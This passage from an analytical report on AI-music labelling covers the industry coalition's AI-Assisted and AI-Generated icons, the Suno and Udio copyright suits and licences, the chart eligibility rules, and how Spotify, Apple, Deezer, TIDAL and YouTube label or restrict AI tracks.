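The experiments on labels mostly compared fully AI music with fully human music, so they don't show how listeners would react to "AI-Assisted". Wu and Holmes suggest studying AI as a tool or creative partner next. If listeners penalise a little AI less than a lot, two labels protect artists who use it sparingly, because a single AI label would group them with people who generate whole albums from prompts. But listeners who don't learn to tell the two icons apart may avoid both.

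Even a small loss of plays could discourage artists from declaring AI use. Suppose a singer releases a track with AI background strings that would earn $10,000 without a label, and the AI-Assisted icon would reduce its plays by 5% (both figures are invented). Declaring the strings would cost the singer $500. If undeclared AI had a 2% chance of being discovered, declaring it would make financial sense only if the singer expected to lose more than $25,000 when caught. The coalition announced no penalty for failing to declare AI. A famous singer might still declare the strings to avoid a scandal, which would do less damage to an unknown singer.

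Wu and Holmes's results suggest that people can also benefit from hiding their use of AI. AI pieces with a false "Human" label led to more engaging stories than the same pieces labelled truthfully. A listener who believed the false label would therefore get more out of the music.

Youbeat suggested that some artists and distributors may resist mandatory labels for this reason, even if they support transparency in principle. Distributors also have their own reason to resist, because many of their customers use AI and could move to a competitor that asks fewer questions. If artists who disclose their use of AI lose plays while those who hide it don't, the labels will penalise disclosure more than the use of AI.

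### Is a change of preference a problem?

The coalition has a good reply to the charge that labels reduce demand for AI music, which is that disclosure is meant to help people act on their preferences. If someone would pay less for a song after learning that a machine made it, they had valued it more highly by mistake. The seller has no right to profit from that mistake, even if the label also helps a competitor. Friedrichsen and colleagues similarly argue that consumers can make informed choices only if artists and services are open about AI.

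People care about many things they can't hear in music. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment, learning that a musician had exploited and intimidated aspiring artists lowered liking by about 8 points, roughly twice the difference for AI, which was uncertain. Critics could argue that an AI label only triggers a prejudice, because the music sounds the same either way. But few people would call the reaction to the musician's conduct irrational, and it is no stranger to want a love song to come from a human being.

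This reply depends on labels being accurate. In Wu and Holmes's experiment, music by human composers also suffered when it had a false AI label. A musician who gets one by mistake loses listeners who haven't made an informed choice. The reply also depends on people understanding the label, since a fan who sees "ai" beside a song may wrongly think that a machine sang it. Before launching the icons, the coalition could test this cheaply by showing them to a few hundred people and asking what they mean.

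Choosing which facts to disclose also raises a question of fairness. The coalition's scheme gives an icon to a singer who uses AI strings but not to one who uses AI-written lyrics, though some fans may care more about the lyrics. Friedrichsen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act, which they think lets people use AI for lyrics or backing music without a label as long as a human oversees the process.

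The music supervisor Frederic Schindler has proposed a more even-handed system, according to Music Business Worldwide. His "Music Facts" would work like the nutrition labels on American food, and every track would have to carry one of four origin categories, including "AI Generated". Human musicians would have to declare an origin too, so listeners wouldn't have to guess what a missing icon meant. The system might not reduce the penalty for AI music, because labelling work as human could make people like that work more.

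## Lawsuits, licences and chart rules

Record companies have sued AI music companies, sold them licences and proposed keeping some AI recordings out of the charts. This suggests that record companies object mainly to AI trained without their permission, not to AI music as such. The coalition's labels don't show whether the AI was trained with permission, so they give record companies only part of what they want.

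### The cases against Suno and Udio

On 24 June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York for copyright infringement. The RIAA coordinated the cases, which accused both companies of copying recordings without permission to train AI models. According to Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training*, the record companies asked the courts to forbid the copying and award up to $150,000 per recording.

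Suno answered on 1 August 2024 that its training was fair use, according to AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc*. Fair use is a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Suno's chief executive called the technology "transformative", because its purpose is to produce new songs rather than repeat existing ones. The record companies argue market dilution, the theory that AI songs can damage the market for recordings by competing with them, even if none copies a particular recording.

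The three majors have since taken different paths:

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled in October 2025 and granted a licence |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025 and granted a licence | Settled in November 2025 and granted a licence |

Universal and Sony haven't ruled out a deal with Suno. They have held licensing talks, which have reportedly stalled, and have tried to get the terms of Warner's settlement through the court, according to Music Business Worldwide.

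The cases have grown. Universal and Sony named only 560 recordings at first, as examples, because Suno wouldn't say what it had trained on. They later gained access to its training data and asked to add 61,026 works. Judge Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 but suggested a separate case. Universal and Sony filed one a month later over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

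Sony had the same experience with Udio. On 29 June, a judge refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in its first case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Three weeks later, Sony filed a second case over 30,117 recordings, as Ross (2026) reports in *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*.

The table multiplies the number of recordings in each case by $150,000.

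| Case | Recordings | Maximum damages |
|---|---|---|
| Suno, first case | 560 | $84 million |
| Suno, second case | 60,202 | $9.03 billion |
| Udio, first case | 333 | $50 million |
| Udio, second case | 30,117 | $4.52 billion |

Complete Music Update's *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (2026) reached a similar total for Suno. A court is unlikely to award that much. The $150,000 rate applies only to deliberate infringement, and at the legal minimum of $750 per recording, damages in Suno's second case would be about $45 million. But even 5% of the maximum would be more than the just over $400 million Suno raised in June 2026, so Suno has a strong reason to buy licences from Universal and Sony.

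Universal and Sony have also accused Suno of bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading, which is a separate offence from copying. Suno admitted in September that it had taken training audio from YouTube with the program YT-DLP, but disputed the companies' right to bring the claim. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026), the accusation may make it easier to defeat Suno's fair use defence.

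In their second case, Universal and Sony cite Deezer's July report that AI tracks now made up more than half of daily uploads. This share is weak evidence of market dilution because most AI tracks on Deezer go unplayed.

### Where the cases stand in December 2026

No American court has yet decided whether Suno or Udio made fair use of the recordings. In the first Suno case, expert reports are due on 28 January 2027 and motions that could decide it without a trial are due on 22 June, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A ruling on fair use is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027. On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until then.

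Suno's defence in that case includes copyright misuse as well as fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Copyright misuse means using a copyright to gain power the law doesn't grant. In the first case, Suno had already accused the record companies of "anticompetitive activities".

The Udio case is at an earlier stage. On 1 December Judge Jeannette Vargas gave Udio until 18 December to hand Sony a sample of its prompts and the tracks it generated from them. The two sides have hired a neutral statistician to help choose a representative sample. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) adds that the court has postponed all conferences without setting new dates.

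Suno also faces claims from outside the major record companies. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and publishers, won a copyright case against it in Munich on 31 July. In the United States, the singer Jason Isbell and other artists accuse Suno of exploiting their voices and likenesses. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge has refused to dismiss their case and that 16 more artists, including The Chicks, have joined it.

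### What the licences allow

Warner and Suno published some of the terms of their settlement in a joint release, which Barchart carried:

- Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its old ones.
- Users with free accounts could play and share their songs but not download them.
- Paying users would have a monthly download limit and could buy more downloads.
- Suno would buy Songkick, a concert listings service, from Warner.

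They didn't publish the price. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, believes Warner also received shares in Suno. If so, Warner would profit directly from Suno's growth.

Suno launched its licensed v6 models on 9 September 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026), it trained them from scratch on recordings from its partners, including Warner, and on data about which songs its users preferred. Warner chose which of its recordings to supply. Suno now shares part of its revenue with the partners, who decide how to divide it among their artists. Suno also plans products based on individual artists, who could choose whether to take part and would be paid if they did.

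Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the v6 training data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Both companies say the new models still violate their copyright, according to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

Universal prefers a "walled garden", in which people can make AI music on a platform but can't download it or release it elsewhere. Udio adopted this model after settling with Universal. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". Paying Suno users can still download their songs and release them on streaming services.

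Because of this difference, the coalition's AI-Generated icon would be a bigger burden on Suno and its partners, including Warner, than on Udio and Universal. A song that stays on Udio never reaches Spotify, so it never carries the icon. Suno songs often reach streaming services, and TIDAL traced nearly all of its fully AI-generated catalogue to Suno.

Believe, a French music company that owns the distributor TuneCore, provides the clearest evidence of what record companies object to. In April 2026 it began blocking tracks made wholly or partly with unlicensed "pirate studios", including Suno. In September it partnered with Suno and agreed to distribute tracks made with the new models, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Suno users were still generating songs, but Suno now had a licence. Believe also gained protections for artists, such as limits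 on downloads and training, so money may not have been its only reason for the deal.

Musicians don't automatically benefit from deals that benefit record companies. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

### Suno's response to the labels

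Suno responded on the day the coalition announced the labels. It said that transparency was important and that it was investing in watermarks, audio fingerprints and other tools to help artists disclose AI use. But it believed "it should be up to artists and platforms to decide" how to handle these issues (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*, 2026).

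This is compatible in principle with the coalition's voluntary labels, but Suno left out the record companies and trade associations that wrote the definitions. It has good reason to be wary of them, since the RIAA coordinated the case against it.

Suno's position also suits its business. Some subscribers pay to download and release their songs, and a label that put listeners off would make this less worthwhile. Suno didn't promise to use the coalition's definitions or to send information about AI use to distributors automatically. If it only gives artists tools for disclosure, those who want their music to pass as human-made can choose not to use them.

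Suno has a fair argument that companies competing with its users shouldn't decide alone how to mark those users' songs. But if every streaming service made its own decision, as Suno proposes, the same song could be labelled AI-generated on one and unlabelled on another, and listeners would have to learn several systems.

### The chart rules

On 29 July 2026, less than three weeks after the coalition announced the labels, 11 music companies proposed rules for AI recordings in official charts. They were the three majors plus Believe, BMG, Concord, Dirty Hit, Glassnote Records, HYBE, Mom+Pop Music and Partisan Records. Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* lists six conditions for a recording made with generative AI:

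1. The AI service is "properly authorised and lawful".
2. The recording is substantially human-made.
3. It raises no concerns about manipulation of streams or charts.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and rights over a person's voice or likeness.
5. Its release doesn't breach the AI service's terms.
6. Streaming services tell listeners about the AI use, as the law or industry labelling standards require.

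A chart must leave out a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of these conditions. This is a low standard of proof, because it doesn't require a court ruling or an admission.

IFPI (2026) adopted the rules the next day. It applied them to the 11 chart programmes it runs itself, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It was also working with its national groups on another 24, including the charts of France, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Australia.

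Billboard's American charts and the UK's Official Charts were on neither list, so IFPI's rollout did not affect the AI acts on Billboard's blues chart.

ARIA's chart rules in Australia, which rely on the coalition's definitions, took effect with the chart dated 31 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the rules also require artists to use legal AI services. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said a chart that rewarded unlicensed AI output would undermine the basis of the music ARIA represents. She also asked radio stations to adopt similar rules, which would extend the definitions' influence to airplay.

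Charts in other countries could reach different results because IFPI's rules don't define "substantially human made" or explain what counts as a manipulation concern. Mixmag MENA notes that chart compilers may have to work out the details themselves. A recording with a human singer over an AI instrumental would be ineligible in Australia, but another country's chart might count it as substantially human made.

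The sixth condition would also make the labels "somewhat less voluntary" for anyone hoping to chart, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026). Under these rules, a singer who concealed AI background strings could lose a chart position. But declaring an AI lead vocal would make a song ineligible, so an artist who expected a hit would have more reason to hide it.

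*Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the music lawyer Chris Castle sees the labels and chart rules together as the foundations of a system for governing AI in recorded music. Castle also expects better metadata to help with royalties, credits and licensing. The labels could help with royalties and credits, but they don't contain the information needed to enforce licences.

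### One track under both systems

Suppose a human singer and band record a song and add background strings from an AI tool that has no licence from any record company. The coalition's label would be AI-Assisted, because humans performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. The chart rules could still exclude the song because the tool isn't authorised. If the strings came from a licensed tool instead, the label would be the same but the song could enter the chart.

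The table compares this song with four variations. It assumes that each song meets all the other conditions.

| Use of AI | Correct label | Chart eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Strings from an unlicensed tool | AI-Assisted | Could be ineligible |
| Strings from a licensed tool, declared | AI-Assisted | Eligible |
| Strings from a licensed tool, not declared | AI-Assisted | Could be ineligible |
| Strings taken out of a walled garden against its terms | AI-Assisted | Could be ineligible |
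| Lead vocal from a licensed tool, declared | AI-Generated | Ineligible |

The labels don't show whether the AI was trained with permission, so a song generated by a fully licensed service would have the same black tile as one from a service that took its training data from YouTube.

To apply the first condition, chart compilers would also need to know which tool an artist used. Complete Music Update notes that artists would have to list their tools and somebody would have to keep a list of approved ones. Detection could help with fully AI-generated songs, because Deezer can often identify the generator, but it is less useful for a human recording with a few AI-generated strings.

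The 11 companies might not agree on which tools to approve. Warner, BMG and Believe have licensed Suno's v6 models, while Universal and Sony consider them infringing. All five proposed the chart rules. If a band had a hit with strings generated by v6, Warner would probably consider the song eligible and Universal might not.

A court victory for Suno wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either. If Saylor ruled that training on unlicensed recordings was fair use, Suno's older models could become "lawful" in the United States, but the chart rules also require a service to be "properly authorised". If chart compilers took that to mean licensed, record companies could keep a song out of the charts because it was made with a legal but unlicensed tool. Suno could then cite the chart rules as another example of the anticompetitive conduct it alleges.

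### Protection from competitors or freedom for artists

One explanation for the AI labels is that record companies want to protect human recordings from unlicensed AI while making money from AI services they have licensed. The lawsuits and chart rules support this explanation. IFPI justified the chart rules by saying that many AI tracks came from tools trained without permission, and that record companies were responding by developing and licensing their own services.

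The labels are an imprecise way to weaken unlicensed competitors, because they also affect licensed AI songs. A song made entirely with Suno, Warner's licensed partner, would get the AI-Generated icon and be ineligible for the charts. If the coalition had wanted only to weaken unlicensed competitors, it could have required the label to name the AI tool used, as IMPALA's own plan proposed.

But Warner may lose less than it first appears, because Suno shares revenue with its partners. Warner can earn money from a Suno subscriber even if nobody plays the subscriber's songs on Spotify. AI labels that steered listeners towards human recordings would therefore protect Warner's streaming royalties without necessarily reducing its income from Suno. Some people would stop subscribing if they couldn't find an audience, but many may make songs only for themselves and their friends.

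RIAA chief Mitch Glazier says transparency lets fans and artists "have it both ways". According to Music Business Worldwide, he told the Wall Street Journal that "flexibility in the creative process" means artists who want to use AI should be able to.

The labels fit this explanation well, since they don't forbid anything. The chart rules partly fit it, because AI-assisted recordings remain eligible. IFPI's Victoria Oakley said that licensed AI offers "exciting opportunities to enhance the creative toolkit".

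Glazier's argument doesn't include Oakley's condition that the AI must be licensed. Licensed services are a small minority of AI music tools, according to Complete Music Update, so artists who want to chart would have far less choice than Glazier's words suggest. They also couldn't use an AI lead vocal, even a licensed one modelled on their own voice.

Both explanations are probably true. The labels alone are closer to Glazier's description, but the chart rules use them to restrict AI. IFPI likely had this use in mind from the start, since it developed the rules in consultation with its member companies and adopted them only 20 days after announcing the labels.

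The two aims conflict mainly when an artist uses an unlicensed tool. Glazier's "both ways" works for a Warner singer who uses strings from a licensed tool and discloses it. A self-released musician who used an unlicensed tool could disclose it just as honestly and get the same AI-Assisted icon, but the song would be ineligible for the charts even if it became a hit.

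## How streaming services responded

Most large streaming services replied to the coalition through their trade association, the Digital Media Association (DIMA), on the day of the announcement. DIMA represents Amazon, Apple Music, Feed.fm, Pandora, Qobuz, Spotify, TIDAL and YouTube (DIMA, 2026). Its chief executive, Graham Davies, said DIMA was following the announcement "closely" and looked forward to "more detailed and accurate AI metadata". He did not say whether any of these services would display the two labels.

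In August, The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* reported that DIMA had said the services were open to supporting the proposal, but DIMA's July statement doesn't go that far. Davies welcomed better data and pointed out that the services depend on others in the industry to supply it.

This was a reasonable point, because the industry struggles to deliver even basic metadata. In interviews for the UK government's *Music streaming metadata report* (2026), creators said that co-writers don't always agree on their shares when they write a song, which delays its registration. They also said that not everyone in the industry uses standard identifiers for writers and performers. AI use is harder to record than a name, since a singer may not know which software the producer used.

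Deezer, which isn't a DIMA member, was more positive. It was "ready to support the development of an industry-wide framework", according to Interspace Music's *DiMA, Suno, and Deezer Respond to AI Music Labeling Proposal*, but it didn't promise to use the coalition's labels either.

As of early December 2026, no major service appears to have adopted the coalition's wording or icons. Spotify, Apple, TIDAL and YouTube have all announced new AI measures since the launch, each with its own categories. The closest match is Beatport's policy. The online store for electronic music said in August that it would refuse fully AI-generated tracks and tag AI-assisted ones. So far, the coalition's definitions have influenced music charts more than streaming services.

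### What each service does

| Service | Who identifies AI use | What the service marks | What listeners see | Payment and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify (AI Credits) | The artist, through a record company or distributor | AI use in a song | A tag in the song's credits | No penalty reported |
| Spotify (AI Persona) | The artist, or Spotify's reviewers and software | The artist's public identity | A badge on the profile, in search and beside tracks | Not recommended by default |
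| Apple Music | The record company or distributor | "Material" AI use in a track, composition, artwork or video | A "Made With AI" label, promised for late 2026 | No change announced |
| Deezer | Deezer's detector | Fully AI-generated tracks | A tag on the album | Not recommended; no payment for fake streams |
| Qobuz | Qobuz's detector | AI-generated tracks | A tag, though reports differ | Removal for impersonation or stream manipulation |
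| TIDAL (until 8 December) | TIDAL's detector | Wholly AI-generated tracks | A tag | No royalties |
| TIDAL (from 9 December) | TIDAL's detector | Wholly AI-generated tracks | Nothing, because TIDAL removes the track | Banned |
| YouTube Music | YouTube's software, declarations and watermarks | Tracks in which AI played a significant part | A label in the player | No subscription royalties for fully AI tracks; less low-quality AI music recommended |

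Amazon Music had not announced a policy by late August, according to The Next Web. RAIN News' *How the biggest music streamers handle AI content* reports that the American radio company iHeartMedia has a "Guaranteed Human" policy for all its stations and digital platforms.

### Spotify

Asked about mood music in August 2025, Spotify said it "doesn’t dictate how artists present their work", according to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025). Artists could use their real names, a band name or a pseudonym. A year later, Spotify announced a badge for artists who aren't real people.

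Spotify already had AI Credits, which use the DDEX format to pass on whatever the artist declares. The AI Persona badge, announced on 11 August 2026, is about the name and pictures on an artist's profile, not how anyone made the music. According to Music Business Worldwide, a profile can get the badge in two ways:

- The artist declares the persona in Spotify for Artists, the service's tool for managing profiles.
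- Spotify's reviewers, helped by "AI investigative tools", decide that the profile seems to show a photorealistic AI-generated person. The artist can then declare the persona or appeal.

Spotify began with artists whose audiences were above a certain size. It leaves songs by artists with the badge out of its playlists and automatic recommendations unless a listener chooses otherwise, such as by following the artist.

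Spotify says it judges identity because artists use AI in many different ways, but whether a profile represents a real human is a question "where Spotify can help make a clear determination". Identity is easier to judge than whether an AI guitar part is "key". The approach also fits an earlier concern, reported in the law firm Bird & Bird's *Sound check*, that discouraging people from playing tracks, by labelling them or removing them from Spotify's algorithms, could be unfair to artists who use AI for part of their work. The badge does not penalise those artists as long as they appear as themselves.

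Spotify also says that requiring 1,000 streams before a track earns royalties protects against paying for AI tracks (Flynn, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*). This minimum stops payments for the many AI songs with almost no plays, but not for popular ones. A fraudster could also get past it by having bots play each song 5,000 times.

### Apple Music

Apple introduced optional AI tags for record companies and distributors in March 2026. On 20 August it told them that the tags would become compulsory whenever AI had made "a material portion" of what they delivered. Listeners would see a "Made With AI" label "later this year". *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reported that the label would cover compositions, artwork and videos as well as recordings.

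Apple defined only one kind of material use: content "primarily derived from a generative AI service". It gave no threshold for anything less. It also didn't say when the requirement would start or what would happen to a company that failed to tag a track.

The labels were probably not live on Apple Music by early December. Apple had given no launch date. When the Guardian asked about unlabelled AI tracks for an article published on 7 December, Apple said it was asking the tracks' suppliers to review them and add tags. On 24 November, MobileSyrup's *Tidal to ban AI-generated music in December* (2026) said Apple Music "only" labels AI music, but that is too vague to show that listeners could see the labels.

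Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, explained in April why Apple still wanted record companies to declare AI themselves, even though it has its own detector. He said that all record companies deliver some AI music, perhaps without realising it, and that they needed tools to find out how much AI their artists were using. But if record companies don't know what they are delivering, many of their declarations will be wrong, even if they are honest. Apple therefore has good reason to check the tags against its detector's results, but it has not said it will.

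### Deezer and Qobuz

Deezer began tagging AI music in June 2025, and GBH described it as the first major service to do so. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of tagged tracks, but since October 2026 subscribers have been able to filter them out. It also offers a tool that scans Apple Music playlists for AI tracks, so some Apple users could check their music before Apple labelled anything.

Reports differ on how Qobuz treats AI music. Music Business Worldwide reported that in February 2026 the service said it would tag AI tracks and remove only those that impersonated artists or manipulated streams. In August, The Next Web listed it among the companies that refuse fully AI-generated music. Qobuz may have tightened its policy in between, or one of the reports may be wrong.

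### TIDAL

TIDAL changed its policy twice in six months. In June 2026 it said it would accept wholly AI-generated tracks, but would tag them and pay no royalties on them. It would not allow tracks that exploited an artist's likeness or deceived listeners. On 24 November it announced that it would ban all wholly AI-generated tracks from 9 December and bar distributors from delivering them. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that AI-assisted tracks can stay.

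Resnikoff gave about 27 million as the number of tracks TIDAL will remove, while *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (Bonifacic, 2026) gave 29 million. New tracks explain only part of the gap, since 85,000 a day would add about 1.3 million between the announcement and the ban. TIDAL expects to finish removing the tracks by the start of 2027, according to *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026).

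AI music kept arriving at TIDAL despite the tags and the loss of royalties. The service's busiest day for AI deliveries was in November, four months after it stopped paying for them. One likely explanation is that an uploader who can still earn money on Spotify has no reason to leave TIDAL off the distributor's list.

### YouTube

YouTube Music began showing an AI label on its "Now Playing" screen in October, according to *YouTube Music rolling out AI labels in the Now Playing screen* (Li, 2026). The bigger change came on 4 December, when Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business development for recorded music, announced that YouTube would exclude fully AI tracks from subscription payouts (*How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, 2026).

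YouTube pays for music from advertising and subscription revenue, and fully AI tracks lose only the subscription payments. If a fully AI song earned $700 a month from subscriptions and $300 from advertising (invented figures), its owner would now receive $300. Some reports said YouTube had already stopped the subscription payments, but Diab wrote that it was "currently rolling out" the change.

Music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to do this and had asked Spotify to do the same, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026). Diab told the Financial Times that "low-effort" AI music was taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect on them so far was not significant. He declined to say how much AI music YouTube had.

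YouTube isn't banning AI music. Diab told Flynn that YouTube is reluctant to exclude whole categories that might find an audience, because it has a history of letting anyone upload. YouTube also has a commercial interest in AI music, because its owner, Google, makes the music generator Lyria. Diab said that musicians who use Lyria or similar tools to assist their work should still earn money and appear in recommendations.

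On the same day, YouTube began to release a tool that searches for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can ask YouTube to remove a match or let it stay, but can't yet earn money from it. The tool deals with unauthorised voice clones, which the coalition's labels don't cover.

### One AI singer on six services

Suppose somebody makes a song entirely with Suno and releases it as the work of Ines Calder, a singer who doesn't exist. Her profile has a realistic portrait and an invented life story. The coalition's label for the song would be AI-Generated. The table shows what would happen on each service from 9 December, assuming the song attracts enough listeners for Spotify to review the profile.

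| Service | If the uploader declares the AI | If the uploader hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | An AI credit, and a badge if the uploader also declares the persona | No credit; a badge only if Spotify's reviewers flag the profile |
| Apple Music | "Made With AI", once Apple launches the label | Probably nothing, unless Apple uses its detector |
| Deezer | A tag and no recommendations, if the detector recognises the song | The same |
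| Qobuz | A tag or a refusal | The same, if the detector recognises the song |
| TIDAL | A ban | The same, if the detector recognises the song |
| YouTube Music | A label and no subscription royalties | The same, if YouTube identifies the song |

A fan could therefore see a badge beside Ines's name on Spotify, a tag on her album on Deezer and no mark on Apple Music, and be unable to find her on TIDAL.

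Deezer uses software to make the decision, so the uploader's honesty matters little there. It matters most on Apple Music and in Spotify's credits.

An uploader usually can't declare AI use to one service and not another, because the distributor collects one set of answers and sends the same metadata to all of them. A declaration that only adds a line to the credits on Spotify could cost the uploader subscription royalties on YouTube and get the song banned from TIDAL. The strictest services therefore discourage honest declarations even on services that impose no penalty.

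### Why one standard is hard

Apple's label depends on whether AI made a material part of anything delivered with the song, Spotify's badge on whether the artist is a real person, and the coalition's two labels on how much of the recording AI made. The next table applies each system to five invented releases.

| Release | Apple Music | Spotify's persona badge | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI song by Ines Calder | Made With AI | Yes | AI-Generated |
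| Real singer's profile, but an AI lead vocal | Probably Made With AI | No | AI-Generated |
| Ines Calder's profile, but humans made the recording | Made With AI, if the AI artwork counts as material | Yes | None |
| Human band with AI background strings | Depends on "material" | No | AI-Assisted |
| Human band performing a song that AI composed | Made With AI | No | None |

The third release is the hardest to compare. Humans made the music, so the coalition would not label the recording, but Spotify would stop recommending it because the singer's face is artificial. If Ines were instead an obvious cartoon character with entirely AI-generated music, the coalition would label the music, but Spotify would probably give her no badge, because it marks only personas that listeners might mistake for humans.

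Penalties make agreement even harder. TIDAL's ban, YouTube's subscription rule and Deezer's limits on recommendations apply only to music made entirely by AI. The AI-Generated label covers more, such as songs by a human band with an AI singer. If YouTube used that label to decide payments, the band would lose its subscription royalties, which would contradict Diab's promise to musicians who use AI as an aid. A service can use a broad definition for a label that has no consequences, but it needs a narrower one before it withholds money.

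The services also have a practical reason to draw the line at fully AI music, which their detectors recognise best. To apply the AI-Assisted label, a service would usually have to rely on the artist's declaration.

Because the services' rules differ, distributors have to ask artists enough questions to satisfy every service. In *Navigating the AI music deluge*, Jorge Brea, who runs the distributor Symphonic, called for the industry to enforce standard policies on AI music. Brea has an obvious interest in simpler rules, but artists would benefit too, because they may now have to decide whether their AI use is "material" for Apple, "significant" for YouTube and "primary" for the coalition.

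Shared data may be more realistic than a shared icon. If the metadata recorded that AI sang the lead vocal and humans did everything else, each service could apply its own rules to the same facts. The newer DDEX fields for individual contributions allow this in principle. They couldn't replace Spotify's persona badge, because the fact that Ines isn't real is about her profile, not the track. Listeners who use two services could also still see different marks on each, which was the problem the coalition wanted to solve.

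### Those with most reason to hide AI

Self-declaration is least likely to catch people who pass off AI singers as human, and a few popular fakes can matter more than many honestly labelled tracks.

Suppose hobbyists upload 900 AI tracks, declare their use of AI and get ten plays per track. People posing as human artists upload another 100 without declaring it and get 100,000 plays per track. Labels would cover 90% of the AI tracks but less than 0.1% of the plays. The coalition aims to inform listeners, so the share of plays matters more.

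Sometimes the person who fills in the form isn't the artist. Scammers have used a loophole in distribution to put fake songs on real bands' profiles and collect the royalties, according to Bonk (2026), *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify*. The scammers won't declare that the songs are AI, and Spotify's persona badge doesn't help either, because the profiles belong to real people.

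Apple's answer is to make AI tags compulsory. This shifts responsibility from anonymous uploaders to record companies and distributors, which want to keep doing business with Apple. In January 2026 Apple doubled the penalty fees it charges them for streaming fraud, according to The Next Web. A similar fee for missing AI tags would give distributors a reason to check what their customers upload. But Apple has not announced one, and without a penalty the rule is unlikely to change the behaviour of people who are willing to lie.

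Detection doesn't depend on uploaders being honest, so it is the best response to songs made entirely by AI, but uploaders can disguise the audio. Watermarks can also identify AI songs if the generator adds them. Suno began watermarking its output in August, and YouTube uses watermarks as one of its signals.

Spotify also planned to add, within months of its August announcement, a way for listeners to report suspected AI personas. Most people can't recognise AI music by ear, so reports based on sound would be unreliable. Fans could judge an artist's identity better, because they can notice that a singer has never given a concert or looks different in every photograph. Some fans will wrongly report shy or obscure human artists, so Spotify's appeals process is important.

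The best system would combine these methods. A service could compare each declaration with its detector's result and have a person review any mismatches. Doing this for every upload would be expensive, but a service could start with tracks that reach a certain number of plays, much as Spotify does with personas. The coalition's labels could work within such a system, although the coalition proposed only the declarations.

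### The leaked record company study

The best test of these methods so far is a study by one of the three major record companies. The Guardian published it on 7 December 2026 without naming the company. The newspaper got the study from unnamed sources, according to *The Guardian* (2026), an account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The record company compared Deezer, TIDAL, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. It found popular AI tracks with no label, and releases that had a label on one service but not on another.

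Neither Anadolu Ajansı nor Houghton reports how many tracks the company checked, how it chose them or how it knew they were AI-generated. The study therefore shows that popular AI tracks can go unlabelled, but not how often they do. The company also had a reason to look for failures, since the majors want services to be stricter.

Even so, three of the services' answers suggest that the examples were sound:

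- YouTube updated the tracks that the Guardian had pointed out.
- Apple asked record companies and distributors to check the tracks with their own models and add tags.
- Deezer said that a future update would probably catch the tracks it had missed.

TIDAL didn't reply. Spotify said that it was working to become more transparent and that it didn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. It repeated that it labels AI personas only if listeners might think they are human. But some of the artists in question presented themselves as human and still had no badge when the Guardian published its article. If Spotify relies on the badge to decide what not to recommend, it could still have been recommending these artists.

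In its answer, Apple left the decision about tagging to the companies that had delivered the tracks without tags, even though the Guardian had already identified them and Apple has a detector that could check them. Anadolu Ajansı, possibly referring to the same answer, reported that Apple had not said whether it would label AI content at all.

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told the Guardian that the services were taking a "very permissive" approach and relied too much on uploaders to disclose the use of AI. This is a strong criticism of Apple, which had the means to check. It is less fair to Deezer, which doesn't depend on disclosure and which the study rated the most consistent of the five. Deezer's missed tracks point instead to the limits of detection.

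Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who used to run the trade body UK Music, rejected the idea that AI music is too hard to police. He cited Deezer's measures against royalties for AI tracks, TIDAL's ban and YouTube's tools against fakes. These examples show that services can act without relying on uploaders to be honest about using AI. But the study found unlabelled AI tracks on all three services, and TIDAL can't ban a song that its detector doesn't recognise as AI.
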